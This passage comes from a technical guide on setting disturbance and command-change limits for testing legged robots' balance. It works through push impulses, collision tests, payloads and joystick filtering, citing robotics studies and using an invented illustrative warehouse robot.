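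Sometimes the data are hard to recover. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that at the final of the Subterranean Challenge, a second robot had to approach a fallen one to retrieve its data. Sensors can also fail before the robot does. *Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019) describes 10 to 15 missions in a research mine, about half of which had sensor failures.

Careful operators keep robots away from the events a tester most needs to know about. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that four ANYmals completed the final event without a fall. But the team limited them to 0.7 m/s, although they could walk faster than 1 m/s, and the navigation software favored routes around high railway tracks. The record is good evidence for robots used in the same way, but it reveals little about how they would cope with the tracks at full speed.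 Safety equipment can also keep falls out of the record. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* points out that there was little footage of falls from the challenge's 2013 trials because tethers caught robots that lost their balance.

Field records can also overstate how often failures happen. Kirdwichai and Tarapore set out to record many different failures, so their rate of one entrapment every 25 m is probably higher than a forester would see on an easier route.

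Near-misses are easy to leave out of field records because nothing obvious happens. At a rehearsal for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the humanoid used by Atkeson and colleagues was stepping sideways through a door when its head guard caught on the frame. Software that estimated outside forces detected a sudden change, and the controller kept both feet on the ground. The same kind of monitoring prevented several falls in practice and in the competition. Without it, the log might have shown only that the robot was slow to get through the door.

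Automatic detection also misses events. The 3-second rule in the forest record excludes any stumble from which the robot recovered sooner. Kirdwichai and Tarapore also tried an existing program that detects entangled legs from joint measurements, but it detected only about 17% of the entanglement in the whole dataset.

New sites may differ unexpectedly from old ones. One forest run covered 227 m with no entrapments, while another had 12 in 200 m, so an average over all eight sites would have been a poor forecast for either. Atkeson and colleagues report that behaviours which worked perfectly in their laboratories failed or became erratic at a DARPA test site, even on supposedly identical equipment. Another team had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Before reusing a limit, an engineer should therefore compare the new site with the written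 operating conditions and, where they differ, collect at least a short new record.

### Where expert judgement comes in

Engineers need judgement to decide which statistic to use, how large a margin to add and whether two sites are similar enough to share a limit, because records alone don't provide the answers. Experienced people can also identify events that have not happened yet, such as a new type of trolley hitting the robot, and use basic physics to estimate how severe they could be.

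But they can't reliably supply the size or frequency of events that nobody has measured. The DARPA competition convinced Atkeson and colleagues that the main problem was the operators, not the robots as they had believed beforehand. They were also surprised by how many wheeled and tracked robots fell or nearly fell. Even specialists like these might have left out some of the most important causes of failure if they had written an event list before the competition.

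When no record exists, an expert estimate is better than an arbitrary number, provided it is clearly labelled as an estimate. An engineer might separately ask three people who have worked with robots in similar warehouses to estimate the hardest shove they would expect in a year. If they answer 20, 40 and 90 N·s, the engineer can plan the first tests around 40 N·s, with levels on both sides of it, but should not treat 40 N·s as a firm limit. The written source should include all three answers, the experts' names, the date, and when measured shoves will replace the estimates.

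## Limits on external forces

The warehouse limit of 45 N·s, sideways on the body, specifies the impulse and direction for a push test, but the engineer still has to decide how high on the body to push, how long the push should last and how quickly it should build up. A limit given only in newtons leaves even more to decide.

### What a limit in newtons leaves out

A force of 100 N that lasts 0.2 s has an impulse of 20 N·s, which would change the speed of the illustrative 50 kg robot by 0.4 m/s if nothing resisted. If the same force lasts only 0.02 s, or one control step, the change is 0.04 m/s and a standing robot would hardly sway. If it lasts 2 s, the calculated change is 4 m/s, but a robot that keeps its balance never gets near that speed because its feet push back the whole time. Depending on its duration, a 100 N force could therefore be a tap, a shove or somebody leaning on the robot.

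A sideways force tips a robot more easily when applied higher up, because it has a longer lever arm. Suppose the illustrative robot stands with its feet 0.3 m apart from left to right, so that its centre of mass is 0.15 m from either edge of its support. If its legs stay rigid, a steady sideways force tips it when the force times its height above the ground exceeds the robot's weight times 0.15 m. The force needed is 245 N at 0.3 m, 147 N at hip height (0.5 m) and 105 N at 0.7 m. Below about 0.2 m, the feet slide before the robot tips.

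The point of contact also affects how people respond to a push. Feldmann and Adrian (2025), in *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people*, pushed volunteers from behind with a punching bag. Volunteers pushed on the lower back moved quite differently from those pushed on the shoulders, so the main analysis covers only shoulder pushes.

The limit also depends on direction. If the illustrative robot's feet are 0.6 m apart from front to back, a push at hip height must reach 294 N to tip it forwards, twice the force needed sideways. In *Control of standing balance at leaning postures with functional neuromuscular stimulation*, researchers pulled on standing volunteers and chose a separate maximum force for each direction. For one volunteer, the maximum was 6% of body weight forwards and 4% backwards.

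Researchers who study human balance also tend to treat force and duration as separate variables. In *Head-Mounted and Hand-Held Displays Diminish the Effectiveness of Fall-Resisting Skills*, a pneumatic device pulled standing people for 0.26 s at a time, and the force was raised in steps of 10 N. If someone could still resist 200 N without stepping, the researchers held the force there and lengthened the pull in steps of 0.02 s.

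### Short pushes and long ones

*Hold Before You Step* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) uses the linear inverted pendulum, the same model that gives the capture point, to work out how the duration of a push changes the force a robot can withstand without stepping. A standing robot resists a push by shifting its weight towards the side it is falling to, but only as far as the edge of its feet, at a distance b from the middle.

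The early part of a push does the most harm, because the movement it causes has longer to grow. In the model, a newton-second that arrives s seconds after the start counts e^(−ωs) times as much as one that arrives at the start, where ω is √(g/h), or 4.43 per second for the illustrative robot. The sum of these weighted impulses must stay within mωb, the limit for a robot that doesn't step, which is 33 N·s for a mass m of 50 kg and b of 0.15 m. The largest constant force the robot can withstand for T seconds is therefore mω²b / (1 − e^(−ωT)).

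| Duration of a constant sideways push | Largest force without a step | Impulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1,740 N | 35 N·s |
| 0.1 s | 411 N | 41 N·s |
| 0.2 s | 250 N | 50 N·s |
| 0.5 s | 165 N | 83 N·s |
| 1 s | 149 N | 149 N·s |
| 2 s | 147 N | 294 N·s |

As the push lengthens from 0.02 s to 0.1 s, the force falls by three quarters while the impulse changes little, so a tester should limit the impulse of a very short push. From 0.5 s to 2 s, the impulse more than triples while the force changes little, so a tester should limit the force of a long push. The limit for a push of a few tenths of a second needs to specify both impulse and duration.

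The values in the table apply to a controller that reacts instantly. In the model, every 10 ms of delay lowers the largest force by 4.3% for the illustrative robot and by 3.7% for the Unitree G1, the humanoid that Kim and colleagues studied. Their simulations matched the G1 figure for delays of up to about 40 ms.

Kim and colleagues also pushed a real G1 by hand through a load cell, a sensor that measures force. They disabled stepping, so the robot had to balance in place. It withstood 21 of 22 sideways pushes of 26 to 59 N, each lasting 0.25 to 1.2 s. In a second test, they pushed harder and harder until the robot failed, and repeated this series 12 times. The largest push it withstood in each series had a median of 69 N, about a fifth of the weight of a 35 kg robot. With the part of the controller that resists pushes switched off, the robot withstood none of the pushes that counted.

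Impulse is a misleading basis for comparing these results with collision tests. A 59 N push lasting 1.2 s would have an impulse of 71 N·s, but the floor would absorb nearly all of it while the robot stood still. Pushes meant to last 2 s were also a problem because their actual duration depended on whether the robot withstood them. It withstood 19 of 38, and Kim and colleagues call that test inconclusive.

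### A collision test with a known blow

Shoves and kicks are hard to repeat, so *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) used a pneumatic linear impactor, a machine that uses compressed air to drive a weight along a straight line. Researchers had already used the same machine to study injuries and test hockey helmets.

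The impactor weighed 6.4 kg and had a flat face of about 15 by 10 cm. It struck the front of Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, at a height of 99 cm while the robot walked in place. Foam on both surfaces protected the robot's sensors. Digit was loosely connected to an overhead rail that kept it from hitting the floor, so the team used the operator's observations and the recorded motion to judge whether it had fallen.

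The team tested three controllers. One planned steps with a simplified model of the robot, another used a learned planner, and the third was an older version of the manufacturer's controller. For each, the team raised the air pressure gradually from about 50 to at most 95 pounds per square inch, and stopped early if the robot fell twice in a row. The robot took 13, 9 and 14 impacts under the three controllers, 36 in all.

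The model-based controller, which Weng and colleagues call statistically the best, withstood an impact with a momentum of 26.376 kg·m/s (equivalently, N·s) at an impactor speed of 4.12 m/s. That momentum is close to the reported average of 26.506 kg·m/s for straight punches by Olympic boxers. Weng and colleagues present this only as a conceptual comparison, since details such as the impactor's surface differ from those of a punch.

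The comparison makes the number easier to picture, but boxers are a poor guide to how hard a warehouse worker might hit a robot. Adamec, Hofer and colleagues (2020) note in *Biomechanical assessment of various punching techniques* that measurements of punches are rare and come mostly from sports science.

#### Why momentum and not force

Weng and colleagues argue that a fair test should specify the impactor's momentum rather than the force, because the force depends partly on the robot. A robot that gives way keeps the impactor in contact for longer, which reduces the force from the same blow. In the tests, the impactor slowed down faster when the robot used the manufacturer's controller than when it used the model-based one, especially at high speeds.

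An impactor with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s exerts an average force of about 530 N if it stops in 0.05 s, and 1,320 N if it stops in 0.02 s. A tester can choose the impactor's mass and speed, but can't choose between these forces in advance.

The impulse the robot receives equals that momentum only if the impactor stops on contact. Some of the impactors in the Digit tests bounced back, and a rebound at a tenth of the original speed would add 10% to the impulse. A tester should therefore set the momentum beforehand and record the impactor's speed before and after contact.

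#### When the harder blow does less harm

With the manufacturer's controller, Digit fell after an impact at 3.89 m/s with a momentum of 24.9 kg·m/s, but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s with a momentum of 27.1 kg·m/s. The latter momentum is higher than the "best" controller's 26.376 kg·m/s, so "best" must refer to that controller's overall record and not to the hardest single impact. The paper also describes an impact at 4.26 m/s, but its text and figures disagree about whether Digit fell.

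With the learned planner, Digit recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s, a difference far too small to explain the different outcomes. The position of the feet may explain them, since the impactor sometimes struck while one foot was rising and sometimes while it was coming down, but Weng and colleagues did not investigate the cause. A collision test should therefore include impacts at different moments in the robot's step, even when the momentum stays the same.

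### Recent push tests on one scale

Impulse allows comparison of short pushes that are described in different ways. *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) pushed a simulated 35 kg G1 with 50 to 300 N for 0.1 s, an impulse of 5 to 30 N·s. The robot recovered in every trial at 50 and 100 N, and in 68% of trials at both 250 and 300 N.

Comparing pushes by force alone can be misleading because it ignores how long they last. Liu's training pushes ranged from 50 to 200 N, but each lasted one control step of 0.02 s and so delivered at most 4 N·s. The strongest test push had 7.5 times the impulse of the strongest training push but only 1.5 times the force.

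In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) hit a real humanoid, the Booster T1, with a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. They estimate an impulse of up to about 50 N·s. A ball that falls 1.3 m reaches 5.05 m/s and has a momentum of 50.5 kg·m/s, so the estimate is consistent with a full 1.3 m drop if the ball stops completely on impact. If 1.3 m was the height above the floor and the ball struck the robot at 0.7 m, it fell only 0.6 m and carried about 34 kg·m/s.

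McCrory, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models*, tested whether a humanoid called Alex could avoid falling by putting a hand against a wall or another surface. In simulations of Alex standing, walking sideways and walking backwards, the largest impulses it could withstand ranged from 15.6 to 23.0 N·s without using its hands, and from 29.4 to 42.3 N·s with the team's method for choosing where to place a hand. The team also pushed the real robot but could not measure those pushes directly.

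McCrory and colleagues do not state Alex's mass, but they report that an impulse of 4 N·s moves its capture point by 1.6 cm. In the pendulum model, this shift equals the impulse divided by mω. If Alex's centre of mass is 0.9 to 1 m above the ground, its mass must be roughly 75 to 80 kg. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues give their robots' masses, so the table assumes 45 kg for Digit and 30 kg for the T1.

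| Test | Robot and mass | Impulse or momentum | Per kilogram | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | G1, simulated, 35 kg | 5–30 N·s | 0.14–0.86 N·s/kg | 100% recovery up to 10 N·s, 68% at 30 N·s |
| Weng and colleagues | Digit, real, 45 kg (assumed) | 26.4 N·s | 0.6 N·s/kg | Recovery with the best controller |
| Chen and colleagues | T1, real, 30 kg (assumed) | Up to about 50 N·s (estimated) | Up to about 1.7 N·s/kg | Recovery without a fall |
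| McCrory and colleagues, no hands | Alex, simulated, 75–80 kg (inferred) | 15.6–23.0 N·s | 0.2–0.3 N·s/kg | Largest impulse survived |
| McCrory and colleagues, with hands | Alex, simulated, 75–80 kg (inferred) | 29.4–42.3 N·s | 0.4–0.5 N·s/kg | Largest impulse survived |

Since 1 N·s/kg equals 1 m/s, the hardest knocks that engineers use in training, at 1 m/s, exceed everything in the table except possibly the ball test, which has the highest but least certain value.

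Small differences in the table mean little. McCrory and colleagues found the largest survivable impulse with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. This works reliably only if a robot that survives one push also survives every weaker push, and Digit did not always do so. Dividing by mass also ignores the robot's height. A 1 m/s change in velocity moves the capture point by 0.23 m if the centre of mass is 0.5 m high and by 0.32 m if it is 1 m high. The taller robot must step further, but it also has longer legs.

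None of these values can serve as a limit for the warehouse, which still has to come from what people and objects there do.

### Leans, shoves, collisions, stumbles and payloads

A person who leans on a robot applies a nearly steady force for several seconds, so the limit should be in newtons. A load cell can measure this force while people lean on a stationary robot or a dummy of the same height. Dividing the force by the robot's weight allows a rough comparison with forces from tests on other robots, such as the G1's 69 N.

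#### Shoves

Measured forces for shoves vary widely. *Forces generated in stabbing attacks* measured volunteers' pushes, slaps and punches for comparison with stabbing. Two-handed pushes averaged 372 N for men (range 108 to 600 N) and 199 N for women (range 66 to 380 N). Pushes with only the dominant hand averaged 172 N for men and 104 N for women. The paper doesn't give durations for these forces, so an engineer can't convert them into impulses.

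In the punching-bag experiments, Feldmann and Adrian analysed the impulses of 97 pushes, each against the last person in a row of five, using a pressure sensor between the bag and that person's back. When the volunteers stood about a forearm's length apart, pushes of more than 75 N·s moved all five people forwards. Some pushes exceeded 110 N·s. *Temporal segmentation of motion propagation in response to an external impulse* (Feldmann, Chatagnon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same pushes lasted 0.69 s on average.

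An impulse of 75 N·s would change the illustrative robot's speed by 1.5 m/s if nothing resisted, more than any collision in the table except the ball. Spread over 0.69 s, it averages only 109 N. In the pendulum model, the robot could withstand up to 154 N for that long without stepping if it reacted at once. It could not withstand a 40 N·s collision lasting 0.02 s without stepping, but it might recover with a step.

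An engineer should be careful about using these impulses as a limit. The experimenter was trying to send a push through a row of people, and few warehouse workers would push a robot that way. The sensor also reads higher when the person in front of it resists more, for example because someone else blocks the way. A heavy robot with its feet planted might produce a higher reading than a person who steps forwards.

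People also struggle to push with consistent strength. The experimenter practised weak, medium and strong pushes beforehand, yet the impulses varied about as much within one category as between categories. *Propagation of controlled frontward impulses through standing crowds* (Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes, 2025), a follow-up with up to 36 people, reports higher impulses than in the rows of five, although the same experimenter pushed. An instruction such as "push hard" is therefore not enough for a robot test. *Effects of anthropometry, age and sex on center of pressure displacement* describes a better tool, a hand-held device that gave 72 adults pushes of a set force and duration.

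#### Collisions

If an object of mass M moving at speed v hits a standing robot of mass m, the engineer can estimate the impulse as (1 + e) × v × Mm/(M + m), where e is the speed at which the two separate divided by the speed at which they met. The value of e is 0 if they move on together and 1 for a perfect bounce.

A 40 kg trolley that rolls into the illustrative robot at 1 m/s delivers an impulse of 22 N·s if it doesn't bounce, and 27 N·s if the coefficient of restitution e is 0.2. The formula assumes that the trolley rolls freely and that the robot's feet resist little during the brief contact. If a worker keeps pushing the trolley, the test should include both the collision and the shove that follows.

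#### Stumbles

A stumble starts at the foot, so a push on the body is a poor substitute. The obstacle blocks the foot, and the force depends on how fast the leg was moving and how hard its motors keep pushing. In simulation, a tester can block the foot briefly and release it if the force exceeds a limit, as if the obstacle had shifted. Pushing the foot backwards with a small force, such as the 15 N in the ANYmal tests, may slow it without stopping it.

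#### Payloads

A payload acts on the robot for the whole journey. A 5 kg box pushes down with 49 N, but it also adds mass that the robot has to accelerate and stop, so a downward force alone does not reproduce its effect. If the box is loose and the robot stops suddenly from 1 m/s, the box can slide forwards and deliver an impulse of up to 5 N·s when it hits the front of its tray without bouncing. A box off to one side shifts the robot's centre of mass towards the edge of its support. Kim and colleagues subtract this shift from b, which lowers the force that the robot can withstand on that side if the total mass stays the same.

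### Why one rate limit cannot serve every force

A hand shove builds up over tenths of a second, while a collision can reach its peak within milliseconds. If a shove on the illustrative robot rises to 150 N in 0.1 s, the force increases at 1,500 N/s, or 30 N per control step. If the trolley's force rises to 2,700 N in 0.01 s and falls back to zero in another 0.01 s, it delivers the same 27 N·s as before but increases at 270,000 N/s, 180 times as fast as the shove.

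A collision force held to the shove's rate limit would take 1.8 s to reach 2,700 N, and the test would no longer resemble a trolley hitting a robot. If the tester applied the collision's rate limit to shoves, a learned adversary could switch between pushing with 150 N from the left and 150 N from the right at every control step. This would shake the robot at 25 cycles per second, which no person could do by hand. If the robot fell, the engineer would learn nothing about shoves.

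Shi and colleagues limited the change in force to a tenth of the maximum per 0.02 s step, so the force takes at least 0.2 s to go from zero to full and 0.4 s to reverse from a full push. That is reasonable for a push by hand, but too slow for the force on a foot that catches on a pallet.

Balance research offers a clearer way to specify a shove or a pull. In *Force-Controlled Balance Perturbations Associated with Falls in Older People*, a motor pulled people at the waist with a force that rose for 0.3 s, stayed constant for 0.2 s and fell for 0.1 s. This description is enough to calculate the impulse, which is the peak force times 0.4 s because the rise and fall each count for half their duration.

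Collisions need no rate limit if the simulator includes the trolley as an object with a mass and a speed, because the contact then determines the force. The time steps need to be short enough to follow that force. Liu's simulator, for example, updated the physics every 0.005 s, which would give only two steps while the trolley's force rises. A simpler option is to change the robot's speed instantly. This makes little difference for a 0.02 s collision, because the illustrative robot can withstand an impulse of up to 33 N·s without stepping if the change is instant and 35 N·s if it takes the full 0.02 s. An instant change would be much too severe for a shove that lasts half a second.

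### A limit sheet for the illustrative robot

Each class of force therefore needs its own limits, and the sheet below sets them for the warehouse. The robot and the records are invented. In the "staged" tests, the engineer asked people to lean on the robot, or deliberately caught its foot, and measured the force.

| Class | Where it acts | Magnitude limit | How it changes over time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
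| Lean | Sideways, at hip height | 90 N | Builds up over at least 0.5 s and lasts up to 5 s | Hardest of 20 staged leans was 60 N, times 1.5 |
| Shove | Sideways, on the body at hip height | 45 N·s, with a peak of 150 N | Rises for 0.1 s, holds for 0.2 s, falls for 0.1 s | Hardest of 99 recorded shoves was 30 N·s, times 1.5; duration typical of the record |
| Collision | Sideways, on the body at hip height | 40 kg trolley at 1 m/s, about 27 N·s | The contact determines the force | Heaviest trolley on site; fastest of 50 recorded speeds was 0.8 m/s, times 1.25 |
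| Stumble | One foot, against the direction of travel | 150 N | Starts within one control step and lasts up to 0.1 s | Hardest of 30 staged catches was 100 N, times 1.5 |
| Payload | On the back, up to 0.1 m to one side | 7.5 kg | Constant throughout the trial | Rated load of 5 kg, times 1.5 for overloading |

The trolley has a smaller margin because workers can't go much faster in the narrow aisles. An engineer who disagrees could change the 1.25 without affecting any other row.

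In a quick check, none of the limits on the body is obviously impossible for the robot to withstand. The leaning force is below the 147 N that tips the robot when its legs are rigid. If nothing resisted, the shove would change the robot's speed by 0.9 m/s and the collision would change it by 0.53 m/s. Both are below the 1.55 m/s that the robot can stop with one step in the pendulum model. The tester needs a simulation or a staged test to check the stumble, because the pendulum model has no legs that can trip.

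The 45 N·s shove has a larger impulse than the 27 N·s collision, but the collision is harder for the robot to withstand without taking a step. Giving less weight to later parts of each push, as in the model used by Kim and colleagues, reduces the shove to about 20 N·s and the collision to about 26 N·s. A controller that passes the shove test could therefore fail the collision test.

During a shove, a simulator can keep pushing a robot that has already moved out of reach, which a person could not do. The engineer should therefore attach the force to a point on the body and end it once the robot has moved, say, 0.5 m away. Another fault, which Weng and colleagues point out, is that a simulated push often keeps its original direction however the robot turns. The log for each trial should record both the planned impulse and the impulse the robot actually received.

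The engineer should run the other four tests both with and without the payload, because a load does not always make the robot easier to tip. Placing 7.5 kg 0.1 m to one side moves the centre of mass 1.3 cm towards that edge, but it also makes the robot 15% heavier. The steady force at hip height needed to tip the robot over that edge rises from 147 N to about 155 N, so the empty robot is the harder case for leans.

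## Limits on command changes

A robot can also fall without being touched if it tries to follow a command that changes too quickly. A limit on force doesn't cover this, so the engineer has to limit the range of requested speeds, how fast the requested speed may change, and how often it may reverse. Other software usually alters a command from a joystick or navigation program before the controller receives it.

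### From the thumb to the controller

In Rainbow Robotics' *Basic Motion Command*, the left stick moves the four-legged robot forwards, backwards and sideways, and the right stick turns it. A separate setting, "Max Command Speed", limits how fast it walks.

A joystick command typically passes through several stages. A dead zone discards small stick movements, so a stick resting slightly off centre does not make the robot creep. Another stage converts the stick's position into a speed. A filter smooths sudden changes, and a cap limits the speed to the permitted maximum. The order of these stages varies between robots, and some robots lack one or more.

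The type of filter affects how fast a command can change. A low-pass filter closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its output and its input at every update, so a bigger jump in the input produces a faster change. With a time constant of 0.2 s, the output initially changes at 5 m/s² for a jump from +0.5 to −0.5 m/s, and at 2.5 m/s² for a jump half that size. A slew rate limiter caps the rate of change, however big the jump. WPILib's *Slew Rate Limiter*, a guide for robotics competition teams, recommends the limiter for joysticks because a low-pass filter also blurs fine movements and delays the response.

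Navigation programs can use the same kind of limiter. The one in Nav2, an open-source navigation system, is meant to reduce wear on a robot's motors, according to Nav2's *Velocity Smoother*. By default it updates its output 20 times a second and limits speed to 0.5 m/s in either direction and acceleration to 2.5 m/s². If the navigation program switches from full speed forward to full speed backward, the output changes by 0.125 m/s per update and takes eight updates, or 0.4 s, to reach the new command. The smoother for the Kobuki, a small wheeled robot, has a lower default acceleration limit of 0.8 m/s², according to ROS Index's *Repository Summary*.

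### Where the limit applies

A rule that "commands may change at up to 2.5 m/s²" is incomplete unless it states where the limit applies. An operator might flick the joystick from one end to the other in 0.1 s, which is 10 m/s² if the ends stand for +0.5 and −0.5 m/s. A controller behind a limiter with Nav2's default settings would receive only 2.5 m/s². Sending 10 m/s² straight to that controller would test it with a command change it never receives in service, while sending it from the joystick would partly test the limiter. Either test can be useful, but for a balance test, the best place to apply the limit is the controller's input, after all the filtering.

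Even there, the rate depends on the interval over which the tester measures it. The illustrative robot's controller runs 50 times a second but the smoother updates only 20 times a second, so the command stays constant for two or three control steps and then jumps by 0.125 m/s. The rate of change is 2.5 m/s² over the whole reversal but 6.25 m/s² over a single control step with a jump. A test that allowed at most 0.05 m/s per step, as the ANYmal attack did, would exclude these jumps. According to Nav2's documentation, running the smoother at a much higher frequency fills in intermediate commands.

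A dead zone placed after the limiter can bring back the sudden changes that the limiter removed. With a dead zone of 0.2 m/s and a limit of 2.5 m/s², a reversing command drops from 0.2 m/s to zero at once, stays there for 0.16 s and then jumps to −0.2 m/s.

Some of these stages are easy to overlook. According to Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation*, a program that sends Spot a velocity command can also limit how quickly the velocity changes. If it does not, Spot may apply default limits. The humanoid in Fourier's *Velocity Control* takes commands from a joystick, a handheld app or a navigation program, and silently ignores navigation commands unless someone has selected that source. A tester who forgot to select it could send violent reversals and record no failures because the robot ignored them. The log should therefore contain the command the tester sent, the command the controller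 received and the robot's measured speed.

Commands can also change when nobody sends a new one. Fourier's robot slows to a stop when its last command expires, and Nav2's smoother sends a stop command after one second without a new command. Losing the wireless connection while the robot is moving at full speed therefore belongs in the test.

### Sudden stops and sudden starts

*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, the study in which a robot's survival depended on which side it was pushed, also tested command changes. It simulated six combinations of robot and controller. The robots were Rabbit, a simple two-legged machine that moves only in a vertical plane; Cassie, a two-legged robot that can also fall sideways; and the humanoid Digit.

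In each run, a robot walked at a steady speed, to within 0.1 m/s, and then received a command for a different speed. A run lasted at most 10 seconds and counted as a failure only if the robot fell. The testers divided the starting and requested speeds into steps of 0.2 m/s and sampled pairs at random. After a fall, they removed the failing pair and any pairs that had led to it, and sampled nearby pairs more often. They stopped after many consecutive runs without a fall, and the remaining pairs made up the "almost safe" set. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave the same set for each combination.

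Rabbit could speed up to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when told to slow abruptly, for example from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s. With one learned controller, Cassie could neither speed up nor slow down abruptly. Two other controllers, one on Cassie and one on Digit, had almost safe sets of similar size, but one coped with sudden acceleration and not sudden braking, while the other did the reverse. Only two of the six robot-controller combinations could both speed up and slow down abruptly throughout their speed range.

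A single rate limit or a single score would have hidden these differences. A tester should set separate limits for speeding up and slowing down, as Nav2's smoother allows, and test each kind of change from several starting speeds. The results do not show how the real robots would behave, and the team had retrained one of the Cassie controllers from published code.

Counting only falls had another consequence. A robot that ignored the new command and kept walking at its old speed would have passed.

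### Slow, fast and in between

In the first experiment, the robot always had time to settle before the command changed. The second experiment used only the two combinations that had done best, and it no longer guaranteed time to settle. The command switched between the highest and lowest speeds that each robot could follow, and the testers varied how often it switched.

The Cassie controller followed slowly switching commands safely. When the command switched very fast, the robot kept its current speed and also stayed up. It fell at frequencies in between. This unsafe band appeared at every walking speed, whether the robot was speeding up, slowing down or walking steadily. Digit fell only in some cases where it was slowing down.

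*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* compares this experiment with the US government's test of electronic stability control in cars, in which the steering angle swings from side to side. The danger of rolling over is at intermediate swing rates, because the car follows the curves when the steering swings very slowly and goes almost straight when it swings very fast.

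Command changes at intermediate frequencies may be hardest for a walking robot because it changes speed mainly through where it puts its feet. Slow changes leave time for several corrective steps, and very fast changes largely cancel out. At intermediate frequencies, the command can reverse just after the robot has leaned and stepped to follow the previous one. The study left the exact cause to further investigation.

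To the team's knowledge, frequently moving the joystick back and forth could also make the real Digit fall when it ran the manufacturer's own controller, though later firmware updates seemed to have fixed this. The team gives no trial counts, but any operator could make that joystick movement.

Increasing the switching rate can therefore make a command test easier, and a robot can pass an extreme test because it has stopped responding. The only protection against this is a frequency sweep that includes slow, intermediate and fast switching. The table shows an invented sweep for the illustrative robot, with a command that jumps between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s at the controller's input.

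| Time between reversals | Full cycles per second | Measured change in speed | Falls in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 0.2 | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 1 s | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 0.6 s | 0.83 | 0.9 m/s | 2 |
| 0.4 s | 1.25 | 0.8 m/s | 7 |
| 0.2 s | 2.5 | 0.4 m/s | 3 |
| 0.05 s | 10 | 0.05 m/s | 0 |

A tester who ran only the first and last rows would report no falls in 40 trials. The measured speed shows that this is a false pass, because at 10 cycles per second the robot makes only a twentieth of the requested change. A good sweep starts slowly enough for the robot to complete every change and continues until the robot's speed hardly responds. The levels should be closest together where the response begins to shrink.

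The result also depends on where the command change enters the system. If the tester moved the joystick and the signal passed through Nav2's default limiter, the controller would receive the full range only up to 1.25 cycles per second. At 5 cycles per second, the command reaching the controller would change by only 0.25 m/s before reversing. The robot might then pass because of the limiter, which benefits the owner but provides no evidence about the controller.

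### Random noise is not an operator

A simpler way to disturb a command is to add random numbers to it. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* did this with TopA, a 20 kg two-legged robot told to walk forward at 0.5 m/s. The team compared two policies, one trained with a learned adversary and one trained without, and ran each 100 times at every noise level.

At the highest noise level, 0.7 m/s for speed and 2.0 rad/s for turning, the policy trained without an adversary succeeded in 12% of runs and the policy trained with one succeeded in 73%. At the lowest level, the success rates were 100% and 98%. The measured difference between the policies therefore depends heavily on the noise level chosen for the test.

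Part of the advantage may arise because that policy was trained with disturbed commands. During training, the adversary altered speed commands, pushed the feet and falsified the measured direction of gravity.

The paper does not say how often the noise changes, so it is unclear whether the noise resembles an operator's commands. It also calls the noise level a "variance" in one place and a range in another. Suppose the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.7 and +0.7 m/s. If the program draws a new value at every 0.02 s control step, the command changes by an average of 0.47 m/s per step, or 23 m/s², which is faster than an operator could change it by thumb. If it draws a new value every two seconds, the command looks more like that of an operator who keeps changing speed.

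Real operators slow down before they turn, hold a speed along an aisle and make small corrections near a shelf, so their speed and turning commands depend on each other and on earlier commands. Commands drawn as independent random numbers lack these patterns. They may include combinations that no operator would use, and may miss a regular back-and-forth movement like the one that toppled Digit.

The results on the real TopA are another reason not to treat 12% as a forecast. Both policies completed an indoor course of about 100 m. The policy trained without an adversary took about 6 minutes, and the one trained with an adversary took 3.1. The noise test is better evidence of which policy tolerates erratic commands than of how either would perform with an ordinary operator.

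### Commands in training

Training ranges are a tempting source of limits because papers usually publish them. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to keep walking when its camera fails. Chen and colleagues trained a humanoid and later hit it with a heavy ball.

| | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0 to 1.2 m/s | −0.6 to 1.0 m/s, or 1.0 to 2.0 m/s for running |
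| Sideways speed | Up to 0.5 m/s either way | Up to 0.6 m/s either way |
| Turning rate | Up to 1.5 rad/s either way | Up to 1.5 rad/s either way |
| Time between new commands | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 12 s |
| Largest possible jump in forward speed | 1.2 m/s | 2.6 m/s |

The speed ranges are similar, but Wang and colleagues' robot never received a command to walk backwards, so a reversal from +0.5 to −0.5 m/s lies outside its training. Wang and colleagues also set commands below 0.2 m/s to zero.

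The intervals are long for a study of command changes. A training run lasts at most 20 seconds in both projects, so it includes only a few commands. *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, with intervals of 0.3 to 10 seconds, comes much closer to an operator who changes joystick commands often. Wang and colleagues used the same command sampling in their simulated tests as in training, so their high success rates don't measure performance under rapid command changes.

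If nothing smooths the command, a jump of 2.6 m/s in one control step is a change of 130 m/s², more than the 100 m/s² that Shi and colleagues reject as uninformative. But the new command then stays constant for at least 8 seconds, so the robot has time to catch up. It would not have that time if the command kept changing at 100 m/s². A rate limit alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the tester also has to limit how soon one change may follow another.

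### Taking the limits from operator logs

The best source for these limits is a record of people steering the robot at its own site. Until one exists, public datasets can provide a first estimate. *GrandTour* (2026) is an open-access dataset of 49 missions, each 3 to 7 minutes long, in which a person steered an ANYmal through towns, industrial sites and countryside. The recordings include the commanded velocity, and users can download selected data streams without the much larger camera files.

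*LocoManiLab* (2026) describes humanoid robot recordings that include controller commands. Operators steered the humanoid with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers for 51.5 hours in simulation and about 9 hours on a real robot.

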